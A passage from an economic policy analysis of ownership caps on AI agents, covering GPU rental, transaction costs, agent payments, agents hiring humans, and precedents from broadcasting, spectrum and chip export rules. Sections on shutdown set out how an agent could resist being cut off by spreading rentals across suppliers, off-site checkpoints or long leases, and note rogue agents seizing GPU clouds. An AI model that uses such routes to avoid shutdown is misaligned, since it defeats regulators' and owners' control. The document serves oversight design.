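The training job needed 72 hours and had a deadline of either 84 or 100 hours. With the loose deadline, the greedy rule saved only 15%, while perfect foresight would have saved 55%. If an agent could save about 41% of the $2.88 rent with the tight deadline and 48% with the loose one, it would pay $1.70 and $1.50 an hour. Both prices are close to the $1.63 user cost, so the cap would barely affect the agent.

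Extra time saves more money than a cleverer scheduling rule. In simulations using the H100 data, Li and colleagues gave a 100-hour job a deadline of 100 hours, and every rule had to run it entirely on demand, at a cost of $4,000 to $5,000. With 200 hours available, their system finished the job for $420 by moving between regions. Agents may also get better at scheduling without human help. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an AI system rewrote its own scheduling program hundreds of times and achieved average savings 7% higher than the benchmark, *Uniform Progress*, without missing a deadline.

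These results assume that an on-demand machine is always available as a fallback, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In early 2026, on-demand H100s were sold out, so an agent that had waited for spot capacity until the last safe moment would have missed its deadline, while an agent with its own GPUs would not have.

### Who can switch off a rented machine

A low ownership cap pushes more of an agent's work onto rented machines, which the provider can shut down remotely, as Amazon and Google do to spot customers every day. This makes the agent easier for a court or regulator to stop. If the agent's company kept its own GPUs, officials would have to find the building that houses them and get inside, or have the power cut.

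Because suppliers can withdraw rented capacity, a regulator has a reason to lower the cap even if that doesn't change what the agent can currently do. The agent in the earlier example used 57 GPUs whether its cap let it own fifty, ten or none of them. If every supplier cut it off, it would be left with only the GPUs it owned. Arbel and colleagues argued that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over it, and under a low cap the suppliers would hold most of that leverage.

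The argument is an inference from how cloud rental works, and it has limits. An owner who wants to stop an agent can switch off owned machines too, so a supplier's ability to cut the agent off matters mainly when the owner is missing or unwilling. Owners of GPUs also depend on others for electricity, and often for data centre space. Suppliers may be unwilling to stop an agent even when they can. Amazon reclaims a spot machine because another customer will pay more for it, but a supplier loses money by cutting off a customer who pays on time, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

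Long contracts weaken a supplier's power to cut off an agent but don't remove it. An agent that has prepaid for six months can keep working after its income stops, and a supplier that ends the contract early may have to justify itself in court. But the machines are still in the supplier's building, so it can shut them down just as fast once it has a legal order. Reserved rentals also expire, while ownership does not. Futurum Group's *AWS Serves Up NVIDIA GPUs for Short-Duration AI/ML Workloads* described how Amazon shuts down whatever is still running when a Capacity Block expires. Longer leases postpone this shutdown, and a five-year lease is nearly as good as ownership for an agent that wants to avoid being stopped. A regulator who wanted agents to remain easy to stop would therefore have reason to count long leases toward the cap.

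Using several suppliers is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose an agent owns ten GPUs and rents 47 more in equal shares from five companies. If one company cuts it off, it loses about nine GPUs, a sixth of its total, until it finds replacements. Preparing for ordinary interruptions also prepares it well for this one. If it saves its work every 49 minutes and keeps the files with another company, it loses less than an hour's work. Moving the files is cheap, since Li and colleagues put the cost of sending 500 gigabytes between continents at $10 to $40.

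Li and colleagues found that regions rarely lost their spot machines at the same time, and that with six regions at least one had capacity about 99% of the time. But each test used regions from a single company, which could have closed the account in all of them at once. Spreading a job over rival clouds is harder because their systems differ and moving data between them costs more. Li and colleagues left multi-cloud jobs for future work, though they built on SkyPilot, an open-source program that already runs jobs on several clouds.

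How well a cut-off works also depends on the supply of GPUs. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero". An agent that lost its supplier then would have struggled to find another. It would have been easier by late November, when The Information reported a surplus. A cut-off also requires suppliers to keep control of their own machines, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that rogue agents might try to take over a poorly secured GPU cloud.

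Suppliers could stop an agent that can move between them only if most of them refused it at about the same time. To do that, they would have to recognise the same agent behind different accounts, which depends on how carefully they check their customers' identities.

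## Transaction costs, identity checks and assets that rent badly

Rental prices leave out transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, checking, contracting with, paying and supervising a supplier, and of passing its identity check. If these costs are high, an ownership cap can constrain an agent even when rents are low. Some assets also have hardly any rental market.

### Why firms own what they could hire

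In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy everything they need in markets. A bakery, for example, usually owns its oven and employs an assistant, though it could rent an oven each morning and pay a different assistant for every batch of bread. Coase answered that using a market is costly, because someone has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. A firm keeps taking on activities until organising one more itself would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

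Oliver Williamson, an American economist, later worked out which deals are hardest to leave to the market. He looked at how often a deal recurs, how uncertain the future is, and how much the deal depends on assets specific to one relationship. A mould for the door of one car model is a specific asset, because it is worth far more to the model's maker than to anyone else. Williamson expected firms to own such assets if they used them often and could not foresee everything a contract would have to cover. Most GPUs are at the other extreme, since thousands of customers can use the same one.

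The bakery can rent or buy, whichever is cheaper. An agent at its ownership cap has to rent or go without, even when a firm in its position would buy, so it pays any transaction costs that owning would have saved.

### Adding a fixed cost to each hire

Suppose each hire costs *F* dollars on top of the rent, however many GPUs it covers and however long it lasts. Hiring *n* GPUs for *h* hours at a rent of *r* then costs

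*r* + *F*/(*nh*)

per GPU-hour. At the illustrative rent of $2.88, this gives the following prices.

| Hire | Price per GPU-hour if *F* = $1 | Price per GPU-hour if *F* = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU for 1 hour | $3.88 | $52.88 |
| 1 GPU for 24 hours | $2.92 | $4.96 |
| 10 GPUs for 10 hours | $2.89 | $3.38 |
| 100 GPUs for 10 hours | $2.88 | $2.93 |

A $50 fixed cost adds $50 to the price of a single GPU-hour but only five cents per GPU-hour to the largest hire. Fixed costs therefore mostly affect agents that hire a little at a time, and would do almost nothing to prevent an agent from briefly renting thousands of GPUs.

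If an agent needs one GPU for an hour every day, owning it costs $27.12 a day in interest and depreciation, plus $0.50 for the hour of use. Renting costs $2.88 a day if arranging the hire costs nothing, and $52.88 if it costs $50. Owning is cheaper whenever arranging each hire costs more than about $25, even though the agent would use the GPU only 4% of the time, far below the 47% at which owning became cheaper without that cost. If the work can wait, though, the agent can hire once a week for seven hours, which costs about $70 a week, including the $50 to arrange the hire, compared with $193 for owning.

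Fixed costs can also push the shadow price above the rental premium, which was its upper limit when hiring had no fixed cost. The small agent with a cap of ten GPUs gained about $148 an hour from hiring 47 more, after paying the rent. If it needed them for only one hour, it would still hire them at a fixed cost of $50. At $150 it would not, and its shadow price would rise from $1.25 to $14.67.

With a cap of 40, the same agent would gain only about $9 an hour from hiring the 17 GPUs it lacks, so it would pay $50 to hire them only if it needed them for about six hours or more. For a one-hour job, it would therefore use 40 GPUs under this looser cap and 57 under the tighter one. Lowering the cap would increase the number of GPUs the agent uses, because a larger shortfall makes hiring worth the $50.

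An agent often pays most of *F* only once per supplier. If opening an account takes $50 worth of effort and the agent then makes a thousand hires, that effort costs five cents per hire.

### Making it cheaper to hire

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies are mostly mental work, which software may soon do for very little. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, and it can bargain for longer than a person would because its time costs only the computing it uses. They expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. If they are right, *F* will fall for an agent under an ownership cap, and hiring will become a better substitute for owning.

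The argument is a forecast, and Shahidi and colleagues identify ways agents could make markets work less well. When software makes applying for jobs almost effortless, employers receive so many applications that choosing becomes harder. Cloud providers that receive millions of automated requests might charge for each one, as websites have begun to. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. AI that makes contracts cheaper may also make firms cheaper to run, so by Coase's reasoning firms could end up owning more or less than they do now.

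Payment is the part of hiring that has changed most so far. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) points out that agents have no government ID or bank account, and that card fees would swallow many of the tiny payments they need to make. x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, avoids both problems. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, describes how it works:

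1. The agent requests something from a server, such as an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required".
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay from its digital wallet.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

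The agent needs no account with the seller and no human approval for the purchase. Nearly all payments use USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), settling a payment on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, costs less than a cent.

Other companies have launched similar tools. In February 2026 Lightning Labs released software that lets agents pay in bitcoin without signing up or identifying themselves. A report the same month described an agent running on the open-source agent program OpenClaw that had bought a server and model credits. In March, io.net launched a service that lets agents find, rent and release GPUs without human help. Its press release, carried in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), advertised more than 10,000 GPUs at up to 70% below the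 prices of traditional cloud companies, but gave no figures for how many agents had used the service. In *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026), Wenbin Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 of the 327,000 devices io.net listed were active on a typical day, so an agent could not have hired 10,400 GPUs there for an hour.

### How much agents buy

x402 payments are public, so researchers can count them, but a payment from an AI agent looks the same as one from any other program. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million by September 2026, as FintecDaily reported. On Base, 87% were for ten cents or less, and agents' largest category of purchase was the use of AI models. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a much lower value after adjustment, $15.0 million.

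Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced payments on Base over 280 days to see whether the money reached anyone independent of the payer. In 21% of payments, the money returned to the same wallet or moved around a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them. These payments could be fake sales or a payment company's internal bookkeeping, but they are not evidence of agents buying from independent suppliers.

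Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, first removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He then used two tests to look for agents among the remaining buyers. The looser test counted any buyer that made small payments of varying size. The stricter test also required the buyer to do this for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to buy from more than one seller.

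| Measurement | Payments | Total value | Value that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million may reach independent sellers |
| Hodge, three blockchains, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like purchases by agents |

Hodge puts agents' spending through x402 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, enough to rent two to five GPUs continuously at $2.88 an hour. His tests may miss agents that pay a single service the same price every time, and they cannot detect agents that pay with their owners' credit cards or cloud accounts. Many agents probably buy that way, so low spending through x402 doesn't show that agents buy little overall.

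Suppliers are also scarce, and a cheap way to pay does not help an agent much if few of them sell what it needs. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers for sale on Base in the main x402 catalogue, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

### Identity checks and suppliers' liability

An agent that works for a company can usually rent through the company's accounts. The company passes each supplier's identity check once, and the agent can then rent thousands of times. Identity checks are a much greater obstacle for an agent if no owner will vouch for it. If each application costs $50 and one supplier in ten accepts, the agent should expect to spend $500 on applications before it can rent anything. If every supplier refuses, it can use only what it owns.

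Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its creator may have died, for example, or live in a country where foreign courts have no power. Since no owner is available to sue, Cowen and Pearson consider how the law could reach the agent through the parties it deals with. An agent would register and receive a cryptographic credential to present when opening an account or making a deal. Compute providers would be the clearest place to start requiring the credential, because today's AI cannot run without compute. The law could also make anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent liable for what the agent did.

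Liability would raise the price of hiring. Suppose a cloud provider thinks that one in 10,000 hires to unregistered agents will lead to a $1 million claim. It would have to charge these customers an extra $100 per hire to break even, or refuse them. If larger hires can do more harm, the extra charge would grow with the size of the hire, so an agent could not spread it thinly by hiring a thousand GPUs at once, as it can with a fixed cost.

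These requirements are part of a larger scheme that would require agents to hold a minimum of capital. Cowen and Pearson cite the economist Steven Shavell's point that the threat of a lawsuit deters people only up to the value of what they could lose. They therefore ask whether requiring an agent to hold assets would make it more careful. They present the idea as an exploratory test, "not as a recommendation", and worry that it might reward the greediest agents.

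This rule, like Delaware's proposed capital requirement, sets a minimum rather than a cap. A minimum and a cap can coexist if they count different assets. For example, a regulator could require an agent to keep $1 million in the bank and forbid it to own more than ten GPUs. The deposit would pay for harm the agent caused and give it something to lose, while the cap would make it rent any additional GPUs from others. A cap that counted money would conflict with the deposit requirement unless the deposit were exempt. Insurance, which Cowen and Pearson also discuss, would avoid the conflict because the insurer would hold the capital.

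Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that some agents would escape their scheme. Some providers, especially small ones abroad, would ignore the rules, and some agents would steal credentials or pay a person to open an account for them. Cowen and Pearson expect the scheme to catch mainly agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". The rest would find it harder to operate, because each provider that complied would leave them fewer places to rent from.

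They also note that identity checks at compute providers catch only agents that rent, not those running open models on their own hardware. An ownership cap would push more agents to rent from suppliers that can check who they are, though without those checks a capped agent could rent freely. But someone would still have to enforce the cap against agents whose machines are in private buildings, and an untethered agent that ignores registration would probably ignore the cap too.

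For now, the newest payment systems make identification harder. Hodge notes that agents' owners can declare themselves in a public register, but that registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants do not register. x402 payments are also so small and numerous that controls designed for human purchases tend to miss them.

### Compute, storage and online services

A rented GPU is a close substitute for an owned one, apart from the differences in price, supply and security already described, such as a provider's power to withdraw spot capacity. The identity check matters less for a large rental than for a small one, provided the supplier eventually approves the customer.

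Renting digital storage is also close to owning it, although a lapsed rental can do more damage. An agent that loses a GPU can rent another, but if it misses a storage payment and the provider deletes its files, it may lose the only copy. Those files may include saved work it needs to resume after an interruption. Keeping a second copy with another provider solves this at roughly twice the cost. In a city with many warehouses, renting warehouse space can substitute for owning it almost as well, but moving goods takes longer than copying files.

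Many online services cannot be bought outright, so an ownership cap takes nothing away from an agent that uses them. An agent cannot buy a search engine, and the developers of most leading AI models sell access to them but not the models themselves. A supplier may still refuse to serve the agent. If a model developer does, the agent can download an open model and run it on whatever GPUs it can rent.

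### Agents that hire people

Nobody can own a worker, so an ownership cap reduces the labour available to an agent only if it limits the money for wages. Otherwise, the labour an agent can use depends on how easily it can find people, tell them what to do and check that they have done it.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for workers and post jobs through software. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies were low. In an account published by Y Combinator, which invests in startups, the company says its service is used in live projects, including a laundromat managed by AI.

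Hiring does not always go so smoothly. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers earned nothing in two days on the site, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. He offered to work for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

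RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. By its own count, it had 539,000 people two weeks after launch and 776,000 by July (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026). It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, but Mehta and Deshkumar think the site's totals count places for workers, since a single listing can offer hundreds.

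It is less clear how many of the employers are agents. Ninety-nine of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no hired worker. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. YeckehZaare judged that 779 offered real tasks, and 72 of those labelled the employer as an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only twenty account names. More than half of the 981 listings were already cancelled, though some employers may have cancelled for ordinary reasons. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

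Supervision is a large part of the cost of hiring people, because an agent cannot inspect the work in person. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the 779 tasks required a photo as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. Among listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75% involved physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. He chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the difference is only a hypothesis. These requirements shift some of the work of supervision to the worker, who has to stop and document the job.

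An agent can therefore hire people for short errands that it can verify with a photo, and it has plenty of applicants. Skilled work that takes months is harder to buy this way, because the worker has to learn the business and the agent has to judge the result. A firm would usually employ someone for that. An ownership cap would not prevent the agent's company from doing the same, because a company does not own its employees.

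### Private data and reputation

Private data is hard to rent. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. People who hold valuable data therefore limit what buyers can do with it. A hospital might let an agent run approved queries on its records without copying them, but the hospital would choose the queries and could end the arrangement at any time. Many owners would not offer even that. An agent can sometimes pay people to collect replacement data, which RentAHuman says it already arranges for AI and robotics companies, but nobody can recreate ten years of a hospital's records.

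An agent cannot simply rent a reputation, because reputation consists of what others know about the agent's own past behaviour. But it can trade through a company that people already trust, or use escrow, as RentAHuman's customers do, in which a third party holds the payment until the job is done. Cowen and Pearson expect agents with a lasting identity to care about their reputation, since most wealth comes from dealing with the same people repeatedly.

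An ownership cap limits an agent's data or reputation only if it counts them, which a cap on GPUs or money would not do. But reputation affects how much such a cap constrains the agent. A supplier may skip identity checks and extend credit to an agent with a long record of paying it on time, while a new agent under the same cap may have to pay in advance or find that nobody will deal with it.

### Specialised equipment and the hold-up problem

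Ownership matters most for equipment that is useful to only one customer. An agent can hire a truck or a standard laboratory machine from several firms, but no firm keeps spare production lines for a product that only this agent makes. A supplier would have to build one and could then exploit the agent's dependence by demanding better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose an agent plans to make a new sensor that will bring in $600,000. It has to spend $300,000 on a design that works only with one supplier's custom-built machine. The supplier offers to rent it the machine for $200,000, the same amount that using it would cost an owner, so the rental premium is zero and the agent expects a profit of $100,000.

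Once the agent has paid for the design, the supplier demands $400,000. The agent accepts, because it would lose $300,000 by refusing and only $100,000 by accepting. An agent that foresees this will not start the project. If it could own the machine, it would go ahead and make $100,000. The ownership cap therefore stops the project even though the quoted rent is no higher than the cost of owning. Premise 4, that hiring costs little more than owning, seems to hold when the agent compares prices and fails only after it has committed itself.

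This danger is small for ordinary computing. Suppose an agent rents a hundred GPUs, and moving its work to another cloud would cost $20,000. If its supplier charged over about two cents more per GPU-hour than rivals did, the agent would save money over a year by moving. The sharp rise in GPU rents in 2026 was not hold-up, because new customers paid the higher rents too.

A contract that fixes the rent in advance would protect the sensor maker if it covered everything that could go wrong. The supplier might keep to the agreed rent but delay repairs or charge extra for them. This is why Williamson thought uncertainty mattered. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, which would help. But an agent has no legal right to sue, so its owner or its company must sue on its behalf. Cowen and Pearson note that an agent outside the legal system cannot enforce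 contracts at all, which makes it especially easy to exploit.

The supplier faces the same problem in reverse. Once it has built a machine that only one agent can use, that agent could demand a lower rent, so the supplier may insist on a long lease or a large advance payment. Either would bring the agent close to owning the machine, and a cap that counted long leases as ownership would forbid the lease that made renting possible.

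A cap on custom-built machinery would therefore be much harder to avoid by renting than a cap on GPUs, but it would do little to restrain an agent that works entirely online.

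## What happened when ownership was limited but leasing was not

In US broadcasting, mobile spectrum and AI chip exports, companies that had reached a limit on what they could own or buy could still lease from others. These companies differ from AI agents in important ways, but they had similar reasons to lease, and regulators had several years to respond.

### Broadcasters that ran their competitors' stations

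The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many radio and television stations one company may own in a local market, so that audiences have several independent news sources and advertisers have several sellers to choose from. A company at its limit could still "broker" time on a competitor's station by buying blocks of airtime, filling them with its own programmes and keeping the advertising income, while the competitor kept the licence. *The FCC's Rules and Policies Regarding Media Ownership, Attribution, and Ownership Diversity* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) describes the attribution rules that determine whether such a deal counts as ownership.

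In 1992 the FCC loosened its limits on radio ownership but began to count some brokered stations, which lease airtime to another company. If a company with one station brokers more than 15% of the weekly airtime of another station in the same area (about 25 hours for a station that broadcasts around the clock), the rule treats it as having an interest in both. The FCC discussed a similar rule for television in the Federal Register (1999), and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) applies the 15% test to television airtime.

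It is hard to tell how much the radio rule achieved, because the FCC raised the limit on how many stations a company could own just as it began counting brokered stations toward that limit. A company that had been brokering a second station could often buy it instead.

Television companies had other ways to run a station they didn't own. Under a joint sales agreement, one station sells another's advertising. Under a shared services agreement, one station may supply another with staff, studios or whole newscasts. The Pew Research Center found service agreements in at least 94 of the country's 210 television markets at the start of 2014, up from 55 in 2011. These figures don't measure how many stations another company effectively controlled. *Media Ownership* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found limited data on how common the agreements were. GAO's *Local Media Advertising*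 (2016) found that some stations had not put their sales agreements on public file, as the rules required.

The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2014) extended the 15% test to advertising. Under this rule, which did not last, a company that sold more than 15% of the weekly advertising time of another television station in its market had to count that station as its own.

| Year | What happened to the rule on television advertising sales |
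|---|---|
| 2014 | The FCC adopts the rule and gives existing agreements two years to comply |
| 2015 | Congress extends the deadline for existing agreements to 2025 |
| 2016 | An appeals court strikes down the rule, and the FCC adopts it again |
| 2017 | The FCC repeals the rule |
| 2019 | The appeals court strikes down the repeal |
| 2021 | The Supreme Court restores the repeal |

In a 2016 notice, the FCC explained that companies over the limit could end an agreement or reduce it to 15% of advertising time. Congress then postponed the deadline and the FCC repealed the rule, so existing agreements never had to comply (FCC, *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review*, 2018). The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether counting advertising sales would have worked.

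The dispute was partly about what gives a company control of a station. In 2014 the FCC thought that selling a station's advertising gave a company influence much like an owner's, but by 2017 a new majority disagreed. Free Press (2014), a group that campaigns against media concentration, wanted the FCC to count shared services agreements too when they amounted to an unauthorised transfer of control. NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, submitted a study by the consultancy Economists Incorporated that found no evidence of higher advertising rates where stations had such agreements. NAB had an interest in that result, and even if the result is right, it only concerns prices. The FCC also wanted to preserve independent sources of news.

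### Mobile companies that leased their frequencies

Mobile phone companies need spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls and data, and the FCC licenses it area by area. In the 1990s the FCC generally allowed a company no more than 45 megahertz of mobile spectrum in one area. It raised the limit to 55 megahertz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003. Since then it has used a "screen", under which officials examine a deal more closely if it would leave a company with more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. They may still approve the deal.

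Before 2003, leasing was difficult because the FCC expected licence holders to keep control of how they used their frequencies. When it made leasing easier that year, it could have opened the same gap as in broadcasting. It mostly avoided this by counting leases of more than a year toward the tenant's holdings, much as if the tenant had bought the licence. The frequencies also still count toward the owner's holdings, so a large carrier can't get below the screen by leasing some of its spectrum to another company.

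For several years, the FCC left one large block of leased spectrum out of its screen. It had reserved part of the 2.5 gigahertz band for schools and universities and let them lease out most of the capacity. Clearwire, a wireless internet company, relied heavily on these leases, as did Sprint after buying it. The FCC excluded the schools' frequencies when it approved a deal between Sprint and Clearwire in 2008, and added most of them in 2014.

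The FCC counted the frequencies Sprint leased from schools toward its spectrum screen, but this didn't make Sprint give any up. The FCC could let companies exceed the screen, and it approved T-Mobile's takeover of Sprint, completed in 2020, even though the combined company would exceed it in many areas. A regulator that counts every leased GPU toward an agent's cap would gain equally little if it routinely let agents exceed the cap.

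A company may still want to own what it already leases. In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $3.5 billion for licences it was using under lease. The purchase would make little difference to a count of its holdings that already included long leases, but T-Mobile would no longer have to renew those leases.

### Chinese companies that rented chips they could not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. For a Chinese company, this is close to an ownership cap of zero on those chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, allows some sales case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

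Until November 2026 the restrictions mostly didn't apply to renting. A data centre in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, the Chinese company broke US law only if it was on a US sanctions or trade blacklist, hid its identity from the supplier or moved the chips to China. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were training models abroad on leased chips. An earlier US rule would have restricted such leases, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took full effect.

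Some of the leases were very large.

| Tenant | Supplier and place | Chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000 for five years | About $7 billion |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion of hardware |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Part of about $3 billion in leases to Chinese firms |

The first two come from press reports collected in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026), and the third comes from *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). These are plans and contracts, and some of the chips may not have been running.

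Nobody has an exact count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have legally bought foreign chips equal to about 460,000 H100s. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that suppliers had almost twenty times as much available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025, equal to about 9 million H100s. Chinese companies could rent only part of that, since they compete with other customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, but that covers only what they own. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also get almost all their computing power from cloud companies.

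Leasing seems to have cost Tencent about as much as owning would have. If the $7 billion covers the full rent on 100,000 chips for five years, Tencent pays about $1.60 per GPU-hour, close to the $1.63 it costs to own the illustrative GPU. The reports don't name the chips, and the price may not include electricity. Buying a smuggled server was more expensive than renting. At the top Chinese price of $3.4 million for eight B300s, the user cost is about $16.50 per GPU-hour on the earlier assumptions, compared with a late-November rent of $10.87.

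Some buyers still chose to own chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. They infer much of the smuggling from trade statistics that also include ordinary servers, so the amount is uncertain. But if the estimate is roughly right, many Chinese companies did not regard renting abroad as a complete substitute for having chips at home. They may have been unable to rent enough, or have expected the United States to cut off their access.

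### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Washington began to close the leasing gap after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones. A White House official said that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. In August BIS was already examining how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules changed, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026). *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the original Reuters report relied on three unnamed people.

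A new rule took effect on 19 November to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions by using data centres in other countries, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. By regulating the supply of chips to data centres, the rule also regulates what their operators may offer to customers.

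The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip power. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end GPUs of early 2025, so 12 million is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. But the threshold applies to data centres, not tenants, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 such GPUs in each of ten unconnected data centres without any data centre needing a licence because of it, provided the data centres had no other Chinese customers.

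Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US companies that file monthly reports.

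Suppliers reacted within days, and some went further than the rule required. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese tenants. Owners put thousands of B300s up for sale, many meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that suppliers or customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

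That is strong early evidence that a limit on leasing affects large tenants. It doesn't yet show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, since existing tenants can still use their machines and some may get licences. B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but at the time AI startups were also trying to get rid of GPUs they didn't need.

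The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, but Congress has not enacted it (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says existing law does not clearly provide. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill would authorise restrictions, so BIS would still have to write them.

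The bill's wording matters for the same reason it did in broadcasting. Senator McCormick's office (2025) defines remote access in terms of cloud infrastructure such as servers, processors and storage. IAPS, a think tank, wants the Senate's definition to cover more kinds of cloud service. The November rule would also leave some gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

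### Where leasing replaced ownership most easily

If the argument about ownership caps is right, leasing should replace ownership most easily where the rental premium is low, the market is deep and transaction costs are small. The three cases roughly fit this prediction.

| | Rental premium | Market depth | Transaction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Unknown, since companies rarely publish the terms | A limited number of stations in each local market | A long contract with a competitor |
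| Mobile spectrum | Varies by deal | A fixed amount of spectrum in each area | A long contract, usually with a filing to the FCC |
| AI chips before November 2026 | Possibly close to zero on Tencent's five-year lease | Millions of chips worldwide | A large negotiated contract, but usually no US licence |

The chip market was by far the deepest, and leases there reached billions of dollars within four years of the first restrictions. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia, whereas a television company that wants to reach viewers in Cleveland can't use a spare station in Phoenix. With so few cases, though, other explanations are possible. Demand for AI computing grew enormously in those years, and Chinese companies would have rented many chips abroad even without export controls.

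The chip restrictions partly worked before BIS limited leasing. Chinese developers could still use advanced chips, but some buyers paid far more than the American price, and others had to run their most demanding work in foreign data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* also lists cost and complexity among the obstacles to renting Nvidia's newest systems.

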